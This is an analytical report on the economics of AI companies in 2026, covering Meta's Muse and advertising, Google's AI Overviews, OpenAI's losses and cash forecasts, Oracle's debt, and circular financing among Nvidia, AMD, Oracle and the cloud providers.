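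A conversation can reveal what someone plans to buy before they look at any products. Meta earned about $5.80 a month in ad revenue for each daily user in the third quarter, compared with at most 23 cents for each free weekly user of ChatGPT. If conversations made Meta's ads 1 per cent more valuable, it would gain about $630 million a quarter, close to what ChatGPT's ads brought in at their holiday peak.

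Meta also plans to charge a transaction fee when Muse buys something for a user, but it hasn't set an amount or a date. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them used it daily, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). If those daily users each spent $100 a month through Muse and Meta kept 2 per cent, it would receive only about $60 million a year.

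Li declined to say how much Muse costs to run. Zuckerberg told investors that he planned to make Muse's use of computing ten times more efficient within a year and that Muse could become highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

Meta still earns little from anything other than advertising. 정 (2026) reported in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* that revenue from Meta's apps was $64.16 billion. Subtracting advertising leaves $1.1 billion, up from $690 million a year earlier. Most of that $690 million came from paid business messages on WhatsApp and Meta Verified subscriptions.

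Meta could rent out computing power too. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that other companies often asked Meta for computing power, and that Meta could sell some if it built too much. Any income from this in the latest quarter was probably part of that $1.1 billion, so it can't have covered much of the $34.9 billion of capital expenditure. Meta would also be most likely to have spare chips when rental prices were low.

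### AI answers in Google Search

In Search, Google mostly earns money when someone clicks on an ad:

revenue = searches × ad clicks per search × price per click

Since 2024, Google has put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above the links for many searches. They may encourage people to search more, but a person who has already read the answer has less reason to click.

The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that had an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of searches that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, and a question such as "how long do eggs keep" may not need a click anyway.

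Google replied that Pew's method was flawed and the searches it studied were unrepresentative. In August 2025, Google wrote that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was roughly stable, but it published no supporting figures. Lost clicks mostly hurt the websites, since Google earns nothing directly when someone clicks on an ordinary result. Google loses some income from the ads it places on those websites.

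Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, also measured clicks on ads, using informational searches for 42 organisations from June 2024 to September 2025. On searches with an AI Overview, the share of ad impressions that led to a click fell from about 20 to 6 per cent. Google has said that AI Overviews increase searches of the kinds that show them by more than 10 per cent in its largest markets. A 10 per cent increase would offset a fall of about 9 per cent in ad clicks per search, but not one as large as the 68 per cent fall Seer measured in clicks per ad impression.

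Still, Google's executives have repeatedly said that searches with AI Overviews earn about as much as those without. This could be true even if Seer's figures are right. People looking for information rarely see many ads, while someone searching for "car insurance quote" is valuable to advertisers and still has to click on something to buy a policy. Google has also begun to place ads in the AI answers.

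The cost of writing the answers is a smaller problem. Google earned about $225 billion from Search advertising in 2025 and handled more than 5 trillion searches, so it earned at most 4.5 cents per search. If an AI answer costs a fifth of a cent, it uses up about 4 per cent of that. Google can afford this, but the same cost would take all of OpenAI's ad revenue, because ChatGPT's ads earn only about a fifth of a cent per message at their best.

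### The quarter when Search fell short

Google's Search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, from $56.6 billion a year earlier to about $63.4 billion. Analysts had expected growth of 15 per cent, which would have brought in about $1.7 billion more.

PPC Land reported that clicks on Google's ads rose by 8 per cent, so the shortfall probably did not come from AI answers taking large numbers of ad clicks away from Google. The price per click must have risen by only about 4 per cent. AI answers may have slowed the growth in clicks, though, and some people may be taking their most valuable questions to ChatGPT instead.

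Meta's ad revenue grew by $13.0 billion over the same twelve months, and Google Search's grew by about $6.8 billion. The two businesses are now almost the same size. Advertisers may be moving some of their budgets from Google to Meta, in which case part of Meta's gain from AI would come from Google rather than from new spending on ads.

A disappointing year for ads would be more dangerous for Meta than for Alphabet, whose capital expenditure also serves cloud customers with signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta would have to pay for its data centres with advertising revenue, and advertisers commit to almost no spending in advance.

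## OpenAI: why losses grew along with sales

Meta can pay for its AI models with profits from an older business, while OpenAI has only the revenue from its models and money from investors and lenders. OpenAI's revenue from July to September 2026 was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss also grew, because its costs rose more in dollars than its revenue did.

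### The accounts and where they come from

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 35 | 105 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Research | 7.8 | 19.2 | 8.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Marketing and administration | 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.9 | – | – | – | – |
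| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 | 9.3 | – | 13.5 | – | – |
| Operating loss without pay in shares | – | – | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Cash burn | – | – | 3.7 | – | – | 45 | 40 |
| Source | Leaked accounts | Leaked accounts | Shareholder documents | Investor documents | Investor documents, press | Press | Press |

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish accounts, but its figures for 2024 and 2025 leaked. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took them from audited documents, which the Financial Times also verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of judging the company on documents the public couldn't see.

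OpenAI disclosed the first-quarter figures to its shareholders, and The Information reported them in June. 龙 (2026) gives the fullest version in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). The marketing and administration figure for that quarter is what remains after subtracting the other items.

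OpenAI told investors in November that its third-quarter revenue had risen to $10 billion, The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Financial Times reported a third-quarter loss of $13.5 billion. The difference is $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which the adjusted figure leaves out, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explained.

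The forecasts are the least certain part of the table. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributed the cash burn forecast to people familiar with the company's finances. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) added that OpenAI had given its investors the same forecast.

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion, including a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to shares. Anthropic's net loss also consists largely of such changes. Without the charge, OpenAI's loss would have been $18.8 billion, close to its operating loss. TechSpot's figure of about $8 billion without the charge is far too low. Some reports put the net loss at $38.5 billion, which is what remained after the accounts assigned part of it to other owners.

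### A gross profit of 39 cents, then research

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent 61 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving users, mostly on inference. That left a gross profit of 39 cents per dollar, or $2.2 billion in total. But for each dollar of revenue, it also spent $1.51 on research and 51 cents on marketing and administration.

Research spending accounted for most of OpenAI's $9.3 billion loss in the quarter. Without it, the company would still have lost about $0.7 billion, because its gross profit was too small to cover marketing and administration.

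The gross profit may also be overstated. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) suspected that OpenAI had counted the computing for free users as a marketing cost in early 2025. The leaked accounts imply a gross margin of 43 per cent for that year, whereas earlier press reports gave 33 per cent. Counting some of the free users' computing as marketing instead of as a cost of sales would explain the difference.

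Most of the research budget probably goes on computing as well. OpenAI's costs for 2025 included $17.2 billion for services from Microsoft, about half of the total. Of that $17.2 billion, $10.6 billion was for research and $6.0 billion was cost of revenue.

### Costs that rise by $4 billion a quarter

OpenAI's costs excluding stock-based pay, calculated by adding its revenue to its adjusted loss, were $12.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion in the second and $20.9 billion in the third. These costs rose by $4.1 billion in both the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by only $1.0 billion and $3.3 billion.

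OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 between the second and third quarters. But each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs, so its total loss grew. For the total loss to shrink, revenue has to grow by more dollars than costs do.

The new revenue came largely from businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half its revenue. New models helped, as did what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts.

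### Why a firm can lose money on profitable models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a company with losses like these can still have a good business. In an August 2025 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, he described each model as a separate business with its own profit and loss. A company trains a model one year and earns money from it the next, while paying to train a much more expensive successor. Its accounts for that second year combine the old model's income with the new model's cost.

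Suppose a model returns *m* times its training cost in the following year, and the next model costs *g* times as much to train. The company's result for that year is:

result = (*m* − *g*) × cost of the earlier model

In a simple example, the first model costs $0.1 billion, each model returns twice its cost (*m* = 2), and each new model costs ten times as much as the last (*g* = 10).

| $ billion | Cost of the new model | Income from last year's model | Company's result |
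|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Year 3 | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Year 4, if the next model costs no more | 10 | 20 | +10 |

Every model in the table earns twice what was spent on it, yet the company loses ten times as much in year 3 as in year 2. It becomes profitable when *g* falls below *m*. The company can get there by raising its research spending more slowly, even if nothing about the models improves.

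Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, described a similar choice. A developer that spends $10 on computing for users and earns $50 from it can spend the remaining $40 on training. Its accounts would then show no profit, but only because it chose to invest the money.

The risk also becomes large. If the third model in the example earned $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the company would lose $5 billion on it, more than four times what it had made on the first two models together. It would find this out late, because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. A developer that expects tenfold growth each year therefore has to commit the money before it knows whether the growth will come, and falling somewhat short could bankrupt it. Amodei made this point about his own company in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported.

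### What GPT-5 earned in four months

Developers don't publish accounts for single models, so it is hard to check whether *m* is above 1. Sevilla and colleagues tried to do this for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They counted everything OpenAI sold in that period, including older models, and estimated the costs from press reports and staff numbers.

Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Non-research staff cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. That left almost nothing, before OpenAI paid Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an old agreement.

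Research spending in the four months before the launch was about $5 billion. GPT-5 made $0.5 billion a month in gross profit and was replaced after four months, so it earned back about 40 per cent of that spending, and *m* was 0.4 instead of 2. It would have needed ten months to recover the full amount. Sevilla and colleagues compared such models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months.

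According to accounts that leaked later, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025, not the $15 billion estimated in the study. Scaling up the four-month research cost in proportion gives $6.7 billion. The leaked gross margin of 43 per cent would also raise GPT-5's gross profit, to $2.6 billion. The model would still have earned back about 40 per cent of its research cost, so the study's result holds up well.

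Counting four months of research is harder to defend, because work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models contributed to GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help its successors. The study acknowledged this and also tried a longer period that included GPT-5.2, the next model. By early March 2026 the whole series had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion spent on research. The study suggested that another three months might be enough to close the gap. At February's gross profit of $0.7 billion, it would have taken more than four.

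Using the whole company's accounts avoids having to decide which research belongs to which model. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.6 billion, or 71 per cent of its research spending in 2024. If its revenue in 2026 is $35 billion and its gross margin stays at the first quarter's level, its gross profit will be about $13.5 billion, or 70 per cent of its research spending in 2025. On this measure, *m* would be about 0.7 in both years. OpenAI's research has not paid for itself within a year, even before counting the costs of marketing and administration.

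Amodei's argument could still hold for other developers. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026 while paying for research on its next models. It also has far fewer free users than OpenAI, which spent roughly $4 billion in 2025, nearly half of its inference bill, on serving people who paid nothing.

### Whether research can slow

The tenfold increase in the example is much steeper than anything in OpenAI's accounts, where research spending grew about 2.5 times in 2025. The cost of a single training run doesn't always rise either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money pays for experiments, so OpenAI can't save it just by training a smaller model.

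Slower growth in research spending would reduce the loss but not eliminate it while *m* is 0.7. Even if research spending stopped growing (*g* = 1), OpenAI would lose 30 cents for every dollar it had spent on research the year before. To break even, it also needs much more revenue from the same research.

The 2027 forecast of $105 billion in revenue would leave a gross profit of $41 billion at a 39 per cent gross margin. In early 2026, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $34 billion a year on research and nearly $12 billion on marketing and administration. Even if it tripled its sales and held those costs at their early 2026 level, it would still lose about $5 billion. A gross margin of 50 per cent would add another $12 billion, which could turn the loss into a profit. Serving costs per token have been falling for years, which could help raise the margin.

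A developer is unlikely to freeze research while rivals keep releasing better models, because its customers would soon leave. Developers might all be better off if they slowed down together, but each gains by continuing when the others slow.

OpenAI also shut down its video model, Sora, in 2026. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that generating Sora's videos cost around $250 million in late 2025, assuming people made about 330 million of them. That is just over 1 per cent of the year's research budget, so closing products of this size won't change the company's accounts much.

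The study nonetheless gave a fairly optimistic long-run outlook for AI developers, in which running models keeps getting cheaper and business customers become harder for rivals to lure away. If only a few developers survive, they may also be able to charge more. The study compared them with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's operating losses totaled $39 billion from the start of 2024 to March 2026, so its investors have to expect a much larger business than Uber's.

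### What the forecasts require

In June 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December, it had changed those forecasts to $45 billion and $40 billion. The two-year total rose only slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI may simply have bought computing power sooner than planned. But 2026 is nearly over, so its higher figure is more certain than the lower one for 2027, which depends on sales OpenAI has yet to make.

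OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 is easy to believe. The company took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months, so it needs $12.6 billion in the last three to meet it. An annual run rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion over those three months.

Reaching $105 billion in 2027 is much harder. At a steady growth rate, monthly revenue would have to rise by 11 per cent every month from about $4.2 billion at the end of 2026, and OpenAI would finish 2027 with a run rate of about $175 billion. Its run rate did not grow noticeably in October or November.

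Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion run rate was $20 billion short of the $70 billion figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. The comparison is probably unfair, because the $70 billion seems to have been a target for the end of the year, not a claim about September. But the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, which left OpenAI one month to add the other $20 billion.

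The cash forecast depends heavily on these sales. If OpenAI's costs, excluding stock compensation, kept rising by $4.1 billion a quarter, as they did in 2026, they would total $141 billion in 2027. With revenue of $105 billion, the loss would be $36 billion, close to the forecast cash burn. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the loss would be about $71 billion, or about $50 billion if OpenAI could stop paying for the computing it no longer needed to serve customers.

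Losses and cash burn can also differ for months at a time. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion, even though its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Pay in shares explains $2.3 billion of the difference. Unpaid bills and customers who pay in advance probably explain some of the rest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.6 billion. Delaying bills reduces cash burn only until they are paid. If OpenAI does burn $45 billion in 2026, it will burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

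### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion to $856 billion

OpenAI has given several totals for what it plans to spend on computing, and they cover different things over different periods.

| Date | Total | What it counts | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | Commitments for data centres, chips and power | About eight years | $175 billion |
| End of 2025 | up to $665 billion | Purchase commitments to cloud providers | To 2030 | $133 billion |
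| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Target for spending on computing | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The averages for totals that run to 2030 assume a five-year period. Sam Altman announced the $1.4 trillion figure in autumn 2025 and described it as the cost over time of about 30 gigawatts of data centres. It included early-stage projects with partners.

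In February, OpenAI presented the $600 billion as a more moderate plan than the original $1.4 trillion, though part of the drop came from counting fewer years. Spread evenly, the original total would have included $875 billion in the first five years.

With its July figure of $856 billion, OpenAI had roughly returned to the pace it first announced. The figure appeared in a presentation for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared it with the February target of $600 billion and noted that "infrastructure" may cover more than "compute" did, in which case some of the 43 per cent increase would be a change of definition.

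The $665 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI gave its shareholders, and it is the closest of the four figures to a binding debt. Most of it isn't on the balance sheet because OpenAI hasn't yet received the service. It is larger than the February target, even though it was the total two months earlier. Unless the target left something out, OpenAI could meet the target only by delaying or renegotiating some contracts.

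According to the same July presentation, OpenAI expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from the burn of about $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan explained that OpenAI's burn can fall while its computing plans grow because partners finance much of the construction. A company such as Oracle borrows the money and builds the data centre, and OpenAI pays to use it over many years, some of them after 2030.

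If revenue rose at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, OpenAI would take in about $880 billion over the plan's five years. Computing and infrastructure would cost 97 per cent of that. Other spending, including salaries and marketing, would depend on money from investors, lenders and partners.

### The delayed listing and the $20 billion round

Early in 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, the largest private round on record, which valued it at $852 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A source told Reuters that OpenAI might list in September at the earliest, at a valuation of as much as $1 trillion.

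Instead of listing in September, OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor demand fell short. It cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By the start of December, it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. OpenAI has moved the listing to the first half of 2027.

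The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) reported that investors worry most about OpenAI's valuation, then about its ability to raise cash. The price looks high next to Anthropic's. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be worth 25 times its revenue run rate, while Anthropic trades at about $1.4 trillion, or 17 times its own. The true difference is smaller, because Anthropic's revenue includes everything customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. Still, OpenAI is asking for more per dollar of revenue while losing far more money.

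OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash at the end of March. On its own forecasts, it would burn about $41 billion during the rest of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so that cash would last until around October 2027 without new funding. Much of the $122 billion had probably not arrived by the end of March. OpenAI's cash rose by about $33 billion in the first quarter, while it burned $3.7 billion, which suggests that it received only about $37 billion of new money. Investors in such large rounds often pay in instalments.

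The $20 billion would cover less than six months of cash burn at the average rate for 2026. OpenAI would sell about 1.6 per cent of the company to raise it, compared with 2.3 per cent at the old valuation of $852 billion, so it could accept a lower price without giving up much more ownership. But a lower price would make the shares it uses to pay staff less attractive and set a low starting point for the listing.

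OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive. Dina reported that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. Anyone who invests in the current round would then own shares worth less than they paid a few months earlier, which is a good reason to wait for the listing.

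## Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI: suppliers and customers that finance each other

OpenAI can plan to spend more on computing than it earns partly because its suppliers help pay the bill. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which rents data centres from Oracle. Oracle, a business software company that has moved into cloud computing, borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips. Some of the money Nvidia invests can therefore come back to it as chip sales.

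### What the companies signed

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the credit rating agency Moody's was already worried that Oracle's new contracts came from so few customers.

Later that month, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. This was only a letter of intent, which sets out what two companies hope to agree. In December, Nvidia's finance chief said the deal was still at that stage (Roytburg, 2025). In February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). At the end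 of that month, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion in its latest funding round.

In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed credit support of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Credit support usually means a promise to pay if another company doesn't. Nvidia could therefore end up paying anything from nothing to slightly more than the investment it never made.

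| Deal | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent; Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead |
| OpenAI rents from Oracle | About $300 billion | Signed, and part of Oracle's backlog |
| Oracle buys Nvidia's chips | No published total | Deliveries under way |
| Nvidia supports the Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion | Committed |

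Nvidia is also an Oracle customer. Oracle said that new commitments from Nvidia, Meta and other companies enlarged its backlog in late 2025.

### Oracle's latest quarter

Oracle's latest published accounts cover June to August 2026. The debt and lease figures below come from Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, and the rest come from Oracle (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

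| Oracle | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 19.3 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue (up 121% in a year) | 7.4 |
| Operating profit | 6.7 |
| Cash from operations | 23 |
| Capital expenditure | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −5.4 |
| Backlog, end of August | 664 |
| Debt, end of May | 129.5 |
| Data-centre leases signed by May, many not yet begun | about 260 |

Oracle's operating cash flow was more than three times its operating profit. Advance payments probably explain much of the difference. Under many of its newer contracts, the customer either pays for the GPUs up front or buys them and supplies them to Oracle to run. Oracle plans capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027 and expects customers to cover up to $25 billion of it.

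That makes the quarter's small cash burn a poor guide to the rest of the year. In July, S&P Global Ratings, another rating agency, forecast a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion for the full year, PPC Land reported. If the forecast is right, Oracle will burn an average of about $12 billion in each of the other three quarters.

In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) put OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog at about 45 per cent, or $299 billion, which is very close to the reported size of the contract. Oracle told analysts on its September call that it expected to turn about half of the whole backlog into revenue within 36 months. That would average around $111 billion a year, more than the roughly $90 billion it expects from its entire business in the current financial year.

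Oracle has leased data centres for 15 to 19 years, but its AI customers have signed contracts for up to five. If the $260 billion of rent were spread evenly over 17 years, Oracle would still owe about $184 billion when a five-year contract ended. An S&P analyst called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk".

### What lenders think of Oracle

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB− in July 2026, one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers, and admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. The other two large agencies rate Oracle one step higher. On 2 November, Fitch confirmed its rating with a stable outlook, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Moody's confirmed its rating the same day but kept a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's was also rating $10 billion of new bonds that Oracle wanted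 to sell.

The rating agencies watch the ratio of debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). By Oracle's own figures, its ratio was about 4.3 in May, while the ratios of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were below 1. S&P, which calculates the ratio differently, expects Oracle's to peak at 4.4 and may cut the company's rating again if it stays above 4.5. At the peak, earnings just 2 per cent or so below expectations would push the ratio past 4.5.

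Fitch argues that Oracle has time because it held more than $37 billion in cash and securities, had raised another $20 billion, and has only about $10 billion of debt falling due in the 2028 financial year. Fitch expects free cash flow to turn clearly positive a year later. Dubitsky thinks the agencies are much too generous and puts the true debt ratio at 9.3. Adding all $260 billion of leases to the debt would raise the ratio to about 13, but that is too harsh because it counts rent on data centres that haven't earned anything yet. Fitch is probably right that Oracle won't run out of money soon, but whether Oracle can carry its debts after that depends mostly on OpenAI.

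Bond investors have become more pessimistic than the agencies. They can insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. On 4 December, the price of five years' cover on Oracle reached a record 384.87 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds costs about $385,000 a year. In early August, Ranganathan reported a recent price equal to about $215,000, then an 18-year high.

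A common rule of thumb turns that price into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default ≈ price of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

If lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, the price of insuring Oracle's debt implies a 6.4 per cent chance of default each year, or about 28 per cent over five years. This is higher than investors expect, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk. Some buyers probably also use the insurance as a convenient way to bet against AI spending as a whole.

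The record followed reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal for the last quarter of 2026 by nearly 20 per cent. The quarter had almost four weeks left, so the figure must have been an estimate. A shortfall of that size fits OpenAI's recent run rate if the goal was about $15.6 billion. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 per cent, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to 8.47 per cent. At that rate, borrowing another $10 billion would cost Oracle about $850 million a year in interest.

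### What is real in the loop

Suppose a chip maker buys $100 million of new shares in a model developer. The developer pays a cloud provider $100 million for a year's computing. The provider spends $80 million of that on the chip maker's chips, which cost $20 million to produce. The chip maker reports sales of $80 million and a profit of $60 million.

Those accounts look the same whether or not anyone wants the developer's model:

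| $ million | Popular model | Unpopular model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's investment, year 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Chip sales, year 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Users' payments to the developer, year 1 | 150 | 20 |
| Most the developer can spend on computing in year 2 without new funding | 150 | 20 |

The sales are real, since the cloud provider runs the chips and users get answers. But the chip maker has paid out $120 million and received $80 million, so it has $40 million less cash and some shares in the developer. If the model is popular, those shares may be worth far more than they cost. If it is unpopular, an investor who took the first year's sales as evidence of demand will have been badly misled. The developer cuts its computing by four-fifths in year 2, the cloud provider has idle chips and orders no more, and the chip maker's sales drop from $80 million to nothing.

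This financing matters more when the seller funds a larger share of its customer's purchases. In 2025, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre contained about $35 billion of Nvidia's products. The letter of intent offered OpenAI about $10 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia would have paid for less than a third of the products it sold for each data centre. The $30 billion Nvidia agreed to invest is 14 per cent of its revenue for the six months to October 2026. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia chips, most of Nvidia's revenue would still come from other sources.

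In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI's revenue covered only about 44 per cent of its costs, excluding pay in shares. Investors and lenders covered the rest, and the Oracle contract partly commits OpenAI to spending money it hasn't raised yet.

The computing is in use. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers in its latest quarter, including 131,000 at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

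### AMD pays in its own shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offered OpenAI a stake in itself, whereas Nvidia had planned to invest in OpenAI. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips and gave it warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. A warrant is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, in this case one cent. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets, ending at $600. Unlike Nvidia's letter, this agreement was binding.

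The warrants work like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. At $600 a share, they would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI still needs cash to buy the chips, although it could sell some of the shares to pay for later chips.

AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost of the warrants, because their share of the company shrinks. Even so, the share price rose by 24 per cent on the day of the announcement, to about $204, which added roughly $63 billion to AMD's value. At that price the full set of warrants was worth $33 billion. The rise in AMD's value was justified, though, only if OpenAI could pay for 6 gigawatts of chips.

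AMD's accounts should show this circular financing more clearly than Nvidia's. American accounting rules generally treat shares a company gives a customer as a reduction in revenue, so AMD's reported sales to OpenAI should be lower by the value of the warrants it gave OpenAI. When Nvidia buys OpenAI shares at a fair price, it reports the chip sales in full.

### Clouds that own part of their customers

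Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in developers that rent computing power from them.

| Investor | Stake | Computing deal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025) | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion from Azure |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic (November 2025) | Anthropic buys $30 billion from Azure |
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 | Anthropic trains and runs models on AWS |
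| Amazon | Up to $50 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | OpenAI raises its $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic (early 2025) | Anthropic rents TPUs |

Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI equals 36 per cent of what OpenAI promised to spend at AWS. But the investment comes early, while the spending is spread over about eight years. OpenAI was to receive $15 billion at the start, nearly enough to pay an average year's AWS bill of about $17 billion. So Amazon could in effect fund most of the first year's spending, and AWS would still record OpenAI's payments as ordinary revenue.

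The stakes also affect the owners' profits. If a cloud provider pays $5 billion for a tenth of a developer, and the developer later sells shares at a valuation of $80 billion, the stake is worth $8 billion. The provider can then report a $3 billion gain, although it has sold nothing. An investor with a large say in a company, such as Microsoft in OpenAI, instead reports its share of that company's profits and losses.

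OpenAI's losses cut Microsoft's net profit by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025. In the next quarter, an accounting gain from OpenAI's restructuring raised that profit by $7.6 billion. This swing of almost $11 billion had nothing to do with Azure's performance. Amazon's net profit of $21.2 billion for July to September 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment in Anthropic.

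Such gains can reverse. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of losses on shares it owned, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Google Cloud's operating profit roughly tripled over the same year. The losses may not have come from Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, since Alphabet has also long owned part of SpaceX.

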